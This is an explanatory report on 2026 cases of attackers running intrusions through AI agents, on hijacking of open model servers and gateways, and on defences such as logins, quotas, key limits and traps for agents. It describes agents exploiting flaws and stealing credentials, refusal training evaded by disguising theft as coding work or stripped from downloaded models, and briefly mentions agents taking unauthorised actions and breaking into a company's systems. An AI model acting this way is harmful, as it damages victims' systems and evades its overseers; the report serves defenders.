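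In September Google had cautioned that it had never seen attackers run a fully autonomous system that found and exploited zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. In the November case, exploit_agent worked from fixes, so it attacked flaws the maker already knew about, which doesn't quite contradict Google's statement. It is still a large step, because the attacker has to write a working exploit before victims update, even though the corrected code makes the flaw easier to find.

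Google's case may or may not have been the first, depending on what counts as an entire attack. Sysdig had already claimed a first for JADEPUFFER, whose agent worked alone from initial access to extortion, but Google's claim also covers research into the flaw before the break-in. Google's John Hultquist said the attacks used no groundbreaking methods and exploited known problems faster and on a larger scale. Google also advertised an AI security product in the announcement.

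On 24 November, Dekel and Fakterman gave more evidence from victims' systems. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Unit 42 tracked more than ten campaigns between July and September against governments, schools and businesses, including logistics and hotel companies. In each campaign, the attackers exploited a web application, installed a web shell (a small program that lets an intruder run commands on a web server), and then handed the attack to an agent.

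One agent was active for 140 minutes over two days and ran about 800 different commands as it mapped the victim's cloud systems, website and databases. It averaged one new command every 10.5 seconds, while Unit 42 measured a median gap of 23.9 seconds when a person was in control. The agent was only about twice as fast by this measure, although the count leaves out any commands it repeated. Another campaign lasted 12 days and involved more than 8,000 commands. Unit 42 also found section headings and notes about the agents' reasoning in the agents' scripts.

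Victims have rarely described such attacks in public. One exception is Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments. In November it attributed a breach to an "agentic cyberattack", according to The Hacker News' *Chainalysis Breach Exposes All Users' Credentials, Forces Shutdown of Key Services* (2026). The breach exposed every user's name, username and scrambled password, and the active codes that keep users logged in. The company shut down some services.

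### Three companies in five days

The security company CrowdStrike reported on 7 December that one attacker had broken into three companies between 4 and 9 October. All three used Apereo CAS, a program that lets employees reach many applications with a single login. The attacker probably exploited a flaw that Apereo had fixed in September. The flaw had no entry in the standard public catalogue, which made it easier for companies to overlook.

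The timings appear in 凤凰网科技's *CrowdStrike披露：黑客疑借AI一周内连破三家公司Apereo CAS单点登录系统* (2026), a Chinese article about a hacker suspected of using AI to breach three companies in a week. At a US logistics company, the attacker spent about three hours copying the staff directory, changing four passwords and forging logins for six applications. He tried to take over the underlying machine but failed. The next day, at a multinational insurer, he took about ten minutes to copy some 9,000 secrets that generate employees' one-time login codes. With these and the signing keys he also stole, he could have impersonated employees even when a one-time code was required.

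The third victim was a US insurer. In less than six minutes, the attacker worked out how the company's own encryption program worked and used that knowledge to decrypt stored credentials. CrowdStrike describes each attack as faster and more complex than the last. The examples support the claim about complexity better than the one about speed, since the third session lasted 74 minutes and the second lasted 69.

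CrowdStrike concluded that a human was guiding an agent. Commands came in bursts, with less than a second between commands and 8 to 21 minutes between bursts. After these pauses, the attacker often changed objectives. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Hacker Breaches Apereo CAS Servers, Steals About 9,000 MFA Secrets* (2026) adds that somebody cleared the screen before major changes in the first attack, which an agent would have no reason to do. The attacker also used stolen data to plan the next steps and repaired tools that had failed.

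The model was probably a customised version of GLM, a freely downloadable Chinese model, according to CyberScoop's *Apereo hacks show how hard an experienced hacker can go* (2026), though CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence in this. If the model was a customised GLM, the attacker probably arranged his own hosting, because a stranger's open server would be unlikely to have it. The case shows that an experienced person can do serious damage without one of the leading commercial models.

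### Why AI use is hard to prove

Investigators can seldom tell from a victim's records whether a person or a model chose a command. Sophos could describe the May operation in detail only because the attacker left the agents' files on a device it could examine. The company argues that the number of AI-assisted attacks is probably higher than any security company can directly demonstrate.

That argument is sound for AI assistance in general, but it doesn't show how much higher the number is. Hultquist told The Hacker News in September that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". This may well be true, but it is an assumption. It also covers attackers who ask a chatbot to correct the spelling in an email, which has little in common with using an agent to run an intrusion.

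Investigators can also make the opposite mistake and attribute human work to AI. In May, another edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. Google believed an attacker had developed the exploit with AI. Hive Security calls the origin "unmistakable" because the script had detailed explanations, neat formatting and comments that seemed to teach the reader. But people who publish code to teach others write this way too, so these features alone don't justify such certainty, though Google may have had further evidence.

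The strength of this clue depends on how common AI-written scripts are. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of AI-written attack scripts are tidy and 10% of human-written ones are. If AI wrote half of all attack scripts, nine out of ten tidy scripts would come from AI. If it wrote only one in ten, a tidy script would be as likely to come from a person as from AI.

Even a script that AI did write may be weak evidence of how the attacker worked. After the makers of PHP, a language for building websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most didn't work and that AI had probably written them. An attacker who downloaded one could leave AI-written code on a victim's server without using a model.

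Speed, as in Sysdig's May case, is evidence only of automation. It is more informative when combined with signs of adaptation. A prepared script could have produced CrowdStrike's bursts, but it couldn't have repaired a tool after an unexpected failure. The comments in the retailer case are persuasive for the same reason, since they referred to results the attackers had only just obtained.

Prompt logs, agents' files and records kept by a model's provider are better evidence than anything on the victim's server. But investigators find them mainly when attackers are careless or use a provider that looks for abuse. An attacker who runs a model on his own computer and removes comments from the scripts it writes is much less likely to appear in these reports.

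### How much people controlled each attack

Sophos arranges malicious uses of AI on what it calls a gradient of autonomy. At one end, a person uses a model to produce something, such as a script, and deploys it himself. In the middle, a model adds to what a program can do while it runs, for example by writing commands suited to each victim's computer. At the other end, AI acts on a goal that a person has set. Most of the cases here belong somewhere near that last category, but the amount of supervision varied widely. The table runs roughly from the most human control to the least:

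| Case | What people did | What AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Malware development, May | Reviewed the tools and later attacked victims | Wrote and tested the tools |
| US retailer, September | Probably passed on every command | Wrote the scripts |
| INC and The Gentlemen affiliates | Chose victims and reviewed every step | Carried out the intrusions |
| Three Apereo CAS users, October | Guided the attack between bursts of commands | Ran commands and adapted to each network |
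| Cairn attacks, August and September | Ran the 25 operations | Carried out attacks as an agent |
| Unit 42's ransomware case | Set goals and made the consequential decisions | Planned and carried out the steps in between |
| Unit 42's web-shell campaigns, July to September | Got into the first server | Explored and attacked from there |
| Google's credential theft, second quarter | Broke into a cloud account and wrote instructions | Scanned for targets and stole credentials |
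| Unit 42's July case | Sent one instruction | Chose targets, but its attacks failed |
| JADEPUFFER | Issued no commands between initial access and extortion | Ran the intrusion |
| exploit_agent | Set up the system | Developed exploits and launched them |

Some neighbouring rows could be swapped, because investigators measured different things. A person who intervenes only twice may have more influence than one who approves every step without much thought, if the attack depends on those two decisions.

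Agents with less supervision didn't reliably do more harm. The agent that chose its own targets in July achieved nothing, while its operator stole data by hand. Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's intelligence work, told CyberScoop that attacks guided by a person worry him more because a skilled operator can supply information the agent lacks. Autonomy matters more when an attacker wants to reach many victims, since one person can't review thousands of break-ins. Google's two cases and the captured agent all fit that purpose.

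The captured agent would belong near the bottom of the table, but it was also meant to run on hijacked models. Among the real intrusions, the clearest example of this is Unit 42's ransomware case, where the intruder used a model taken from a company he had already broken into. One likely reason the real intrusions differ from the captured agent is that an intruder who expects a ransom can pay for a better model than the small ones common on open servers.

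## How owners and providers can stop models being used this way

The simplest way to stop strangers from using a model is to require a login or take its endpoint off the public internet. The three visitors that Zenity Labs caught with a decoy in March 2026 exploited no software flaw. They entered the decoy's address in programs that work with many models, as a legitimate user would.

### Model servers

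Default settings explain many of the open servers. Ollama has no login but stays private until its owner changes a setting. LiteLLM, the gateway program, is riskier. According to Zenity Labs, it accepts connections from other computers as soon as it starts, and it accepts any key until the owner sets a master key. Security Arsenal, a security company, says that many owners have copied the example master key from LiteLLM's setup instructions unchanged, and that attackers try it. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* lists Marimo, Flowise, Langflow and two databases among the other AI tools that ship without a login. These defaults are convenient for a developer trying out a program on a laptop, but dangerous on a server with a public address.

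Someone who uses a model only on the computer where it runs can leave Ollama on its default setting. For access from elsewhere, Zenity Labs recommends a private network or a program that checks who sent each request before it reaches the model. Kaspersky also suggests a list of permitted network addresses, and prefers logins that expire quickly to API keys alone. Anyone who copies a permanent key can keep using it until the owner notices.

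These companies don't measure how much hijacking a login prevents, but the attackers' methods suggest that it would prevent most of it. In *How many states are there in the United States?*, Stevens (2026) describes a honeypot that kept receiving the question in his title, which GreyNoise's decoys had also recorded. He concludes that the senders were looking for open models to use. A server that requires a login won't answer the question, and senders with thousands of other addresses to try have little reason to persist.

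A login can itself be faulty. Wiz, a cloud-security company, found that part of LiteLLM let visitors in even when their key failed the check, and later saw attackers use this flaw on its honeypots. A server that outsiders can't reach is safer because its security doesn't depend on the login working.

Owners can also watch for misuse, since an agent's program sends its full instructions with every request. Zenity Labs suggests looking for very long requests, large sets of tool definitions, and requests for models that the server doesn't have. The captured agent's 74 tool definitions would look odd on a home server whose owner only chats with the model, but less so at a company whose programmers use coding agents, which also send long instructions. Zenity's sensors blocked the Strix operator, so monitoring can work, but they were on a decoy where every visitor was suspicious.

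Usage quotas, which Kaspersky also recommends, need less attention from the owner. At one step every 20 seconds, the captured agent would make 4,320 requests a day. A limit of 500 a day would cut its use of that server by 88% and still leave enough for one person's chats. However, the agent could keep up its pace by rotating between nine servers with the same limit.

### Tools connected to a model

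An intruder who reaches a model's tools can do more damage than one who only uses the model. OffSeq, a site that collects threat reports, summarises an experiment in which researchers left a decoy MCP server open between May and July 2026. About 1,000 sources reached it, 596 used its protocol and 24 exploited it. Those 24 ran 628 commands, read files 255 times and queried a store of secrets 248 times. Tool calls rose from 39 in May to 877 by mid-July.

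According to OffSeq's summary, intruders later used three of the stolen credentials on a live Amazon cloud account and, in two cases, ran AI models there. The captured agent's instructions allowed for the same steps. The summary is evidence that these steps work, though it doesn't specify whether an agent carried them out.

Kaspersky recommends separate credentials for the model and its tools, so that a login stolen from one doesn't give access to the other. Narrow permissions also help, because a tool that can read only one folder can't expose passwords stored in another.

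Government guidance on AI agents gives similar advice. On 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises organisations to introduce agents gradually, keep them to low-risk tasks, restrict their privileges and monitor them continuously.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the co-authors, also published its own guidance. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that it tells organisations to consider how someone could misuse or manipulate an agent, and to plan for losing control of it. The NCSC added interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models had taken unauthorised actions. This advice recommends running agents in a sandbox, an environment isolated from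 other systems, with human oversight and tightly controlled access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026) adds that organisations should be able to shut an agent down immediately. Formal guidance will eventually replace the interim advice.

The NCSC advises organisations that run their own agents on how to limit what an intruder gains by taking one over. The measures it recommends don't restrain an attacker's agent that brings its own tools. Unit 42's ransomware case provides some evidence for restricting privileges, because the victim's controls on code changes stopped the intruder's agents from planting hidden access.

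### A break-in at a gateway

A gateway holds keys for several providers, so a single break-in can expose all of them. Microsoft's *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (26 August 2026) describes such a break-in at a LiteLLM gateway. Microsoft has high confidence that the intruders got in through the gateway's exposed interface, probably by combining two known flaws. One let a logged-in user run commands on the server, and the other could let outsiders bypass the login.

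The intruders ran their commands as part of the gateway program, so they could read whatever it could. They first copied its settings, which can include the providers' keys, the LiteLLM master key and the login for the gateway's database. They then downloaded disguised programs, removed other criminals' cryptominers and prepared the server for their own.

Next, the intruders used the database login to copy the gateway's records of models and virtual keys, which the gateway issues to teams or applications in place of the providers' own keys. They then added their own login so they could return. Microsoft doesn't report that they used the stolen keys to run models.

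Microsoft's recommendations would have affected these stages differently:

| What the intruders did | What could have interrupted it |
|---|---|
| Broke in through the exposed interface | Installing security fixes promptly and keeping management pages off the internet |
| Copied keys from the running program | Keeping provider keys in a separate, managed store, though this is only a partial barrier |
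| Downloaded programs and sent out stolen data | Blocking all outgoing connections except those the gateway needs |
| Prepared the server for mining | Alerts when the gateway starts unexpected programs |
| Copied keys from the database | Narrow database permissions, though the gateway has to read some of the same records |
| Added their own login | Alerts when someone changes the list of accepted login keys |

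Fixing the flaws would have kept the intruders from getting in this way, and blocking outgoing connections would have made it much harder to get the keys out. Keeping keys in a separate store offers limited protection, because the gateway still has to fetch them and an intruder who controls it may be able to do the same. Wiz saw attackers read a LiteLLM master key from the running program's memory. Putting the database on a private network, which Microsoft also recommends, wouldn't have stopped these intruders, because their requests came from the gateway.

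Owners also have to install fixes quickly, because waiting for a monthly maintenance day can give attackers several weeks to exploit a flaw. According to Sophos, attackers exploited another LiteLLM flaw within 36 hours. Wiz says attackers often start work when a fix appears in a program's public code, before the flaw has an entry in the standard catalogue.

After a break-in, the owner has to replace the keys. It is safer to cancel the old ones at once but create new ones only after rebuilding the server. In a second case that Microsoft investigated, the intruders altered RAGFlow, a program that helps models search documents, so that it sent them any provider key that someone entered later. An owner who entered new keys before rebuilding the server would have given those away too.

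Monitoring has caught at least one similar break-in. Expert Insights' *Amazon Bedrock AI Gateway Compromised By Cryptomining Malware* (2026) reports that the security company Darktrace noticed a LiteLLM server repeatedly contacting mining infrastructure on 12 June, after the server downloaded the mining program XMRig. A miner is easier to detect than a thief who copies the keys and leaves, because it has to keep communicating with its mining pool.

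### Limits on keys

Short-lived keys stop attackers from using old leaks, because the leaked keys have already expired. Many of Google's LLMjacking victims had left credentials in public code, where almost no one would have found a one-hour key in time to use it. Short-lived keys offer less protection against an intruder who is still on the server, because the intruder can copy each new key as it arrives.

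Microsoft also recommends giving each team its own virtual key with a spending limit. The gateway can enforce that limit only on requests that pass through it. A thief who has the key issued by the provider can send requests straight to the provider, so the owner needs a second limit in the provider's account. An intruder who controls that account may be able to raise the second limit.

A spending limit protects the owner's budget better than it protects the attacker's targets. At the illustrative cost of just under seven cents a step, a $500 limit still lets an attacker run the captured agent on a stolen key for about 7,400 steps, enough for almost 25 attacks of 300 steps each. Once the attacker reaches the limit, the team can't use the model either.

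### Commercial providers

The provider of a commercial model receives every request a thief makes with a stolen key, so it can look for the same signs that the owner of a private server can. It can also compare accounts, which a single owner can't. Anthropic's discovery of the espionage group in 2025 is good evidence that this can work, but it is hard to tell from a provider's successes how many attacks it misses. Cancelling a stolen key is less effective against a reseller, who can switch to another key from his pool.

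Training models to refuse has had mixed results. GPT-5.4 often refused in Palisade's tests, but most of the attackers in Talos's logs got the help they wanted. It is hard for a model to know when to refuse because much of an attack looks like normal work. Poireault reports that the captured agent's instructions disguised credential theft as legitimate software development. Programmers also ask coding agents to read settings files, and a model that always refused to do this would be of little use to them, so the model or its provider has to judge the request from what came before it.

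Refusals can also obstruct defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, Hugging Face tried to analyse almost 17,600 attacker actions with leading commercial models, according to Radware's *Cyberthreats Reach the Automated Tipping Point*. The models' safeguards kept blocking the work, so the team switched to GLM 5.2, a freely downloadable model. Providers could loosen the rules for security teams whose identity they have checked, but a key stolen from such a team would be especially valuable.

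### Downloadable models on other people's servers

None of these measures work on a downloaded model running on someone else's server, because the company that released it has no key to cancel. The copy keeps its refusal training, but anyone with the skill can remove it and share the altered model. The Raspberry Pi decoy that Kaspersky describes advertised a version of Qwen3-Coder altered this way.

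The owner can still close the server, but someone may have to tell them it is open. Internet providers and hosting companies could warn owners because they know which customer has which address. It isn't clear how many owners would respond. Providers could also block outside connections to the port (the numbered entrance) that Ollama normally uses, though this would inconvenience people who opened it on purpose.

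Ollama's developers could instead make the software require a password whenever an owner opens it to other computers. This would protect new users even if they didn't know about the danger, but existing servers would stay open until their owners updated them. The change would probably do more than advice does, but it hasn't been tested.

Closing servers makes models harder to find but doesn't end the supply. If owners closed 90% of the roughly 20,000 servers open at any one time, about 2,000 would remain, and an agent needs only one at a time.

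### The computers under attack

The captured agent's targets can defend themselves without knowing where its model runs. Symantec's researchers found no new technique in its instructions, so the usual defences apply. Owners of web servers can install security fixes, keep settings files out of public folders, require a login for programs such as Jupyter and look for cryptominers. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre gives the same general advice about flaws that advanced AI discovers, and its *Frontier AI* (2026) calls effective security controls the best line of defence.

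There is some evidence that ordinary defences work. Sophos' *When the attacker is an AI agent* describes an attack that was "loud" and set off detections the company already had. Sophos argues that the same signals reveal human and AI intruders, but AI makes the attacks faster. An alert that someone reads the next morning is too late to stop an intruder like the one who decrypted an insurer's stored credentials in under six minutes.

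The attack on the US retailer shows the risk of relying on one control. Security software stopped all the intruders' harmful programs, but they took over another server the next day. Blocking an attack gives the victim time to find out how the intruders got in, but the victim still has to investigate.

Defenders can also set traps for AI agents. *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, a research paper, presents 15 techniques, including fake credentials that expose an AI intruder and loops that keep an agent busy. The traps had a 100% success rate in tests on 11 deliberately vulnerable practice machines. They are designed to work without knowledge of the attacker's model, which is useful when an agent may switch between hijacked models. Real networks are larger and messier than practice machines, and operators who learn of a trap can tell their agents to avoid it.

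The researchers also got agents to run untrusted code, which could give defenders access to an attacker's own systems. Striking back this way is much riskier than confusing an agent. In the cloud case Google described, the attack came from a victim's account, so a defender who struck back would have hit another victim.

### People who use free endpoints

Whoever runs a model endpoint can read everything in the requests sent to it. Encryption protects a request in transit, but the endpoint's software has to decrypt it before the model can process it. Symantec obtained the captured agent's instructions this way, and ordinary developers face the same exposure when they connect their coding agents to a "free" model.

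A diary published on 31 August 2026 by the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on the internet, gives an example. Ullrich (2026), in *SANS Stormcast Tuesday, September 1st, 2026*, explains that his colleague Renato set up a decoy that imitated Ollama and offered a few unremarkable models. After scanners found it, people began asking for models it had never offered. Ullrich infers that someone was advertising the decoy to clients as a leading model, such as the latest Claude Opus. Security Arsenal's *Malicious 'Free' LLM Endpoints Are Harvesting Coding-Agent Sessions* (2026) reports that directories of free services for developers listed the decoy under more desirable model names.

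A developer's coding agent then connected to the decoy. According to OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap*, the decoy received the session's history, the folders the agent was working in, output from the developer's files and a list of the agent's tools. The developer may not have known that the endpoint belonged to a stranger who had never agreed to share it.

A dishonest owner could do more than read the session. An agent carries out the actions that a model's reply requests, so the owner could send back a command to copy passwords or install a program. The SANS decoy didn't trigger any tools, and one decoy isn't enough to tell how often real owners abuse such connections. Ullrich compares the risk to that of pirated games, which often contain malicious software.

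Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and keeping passwords and cloud credentials out of their reach. These precautions limit what a hostile reply can do, but the agent still has to send its work to the endpoint. Ullrich advises finding out what an agent connects to and using only providers you trust.
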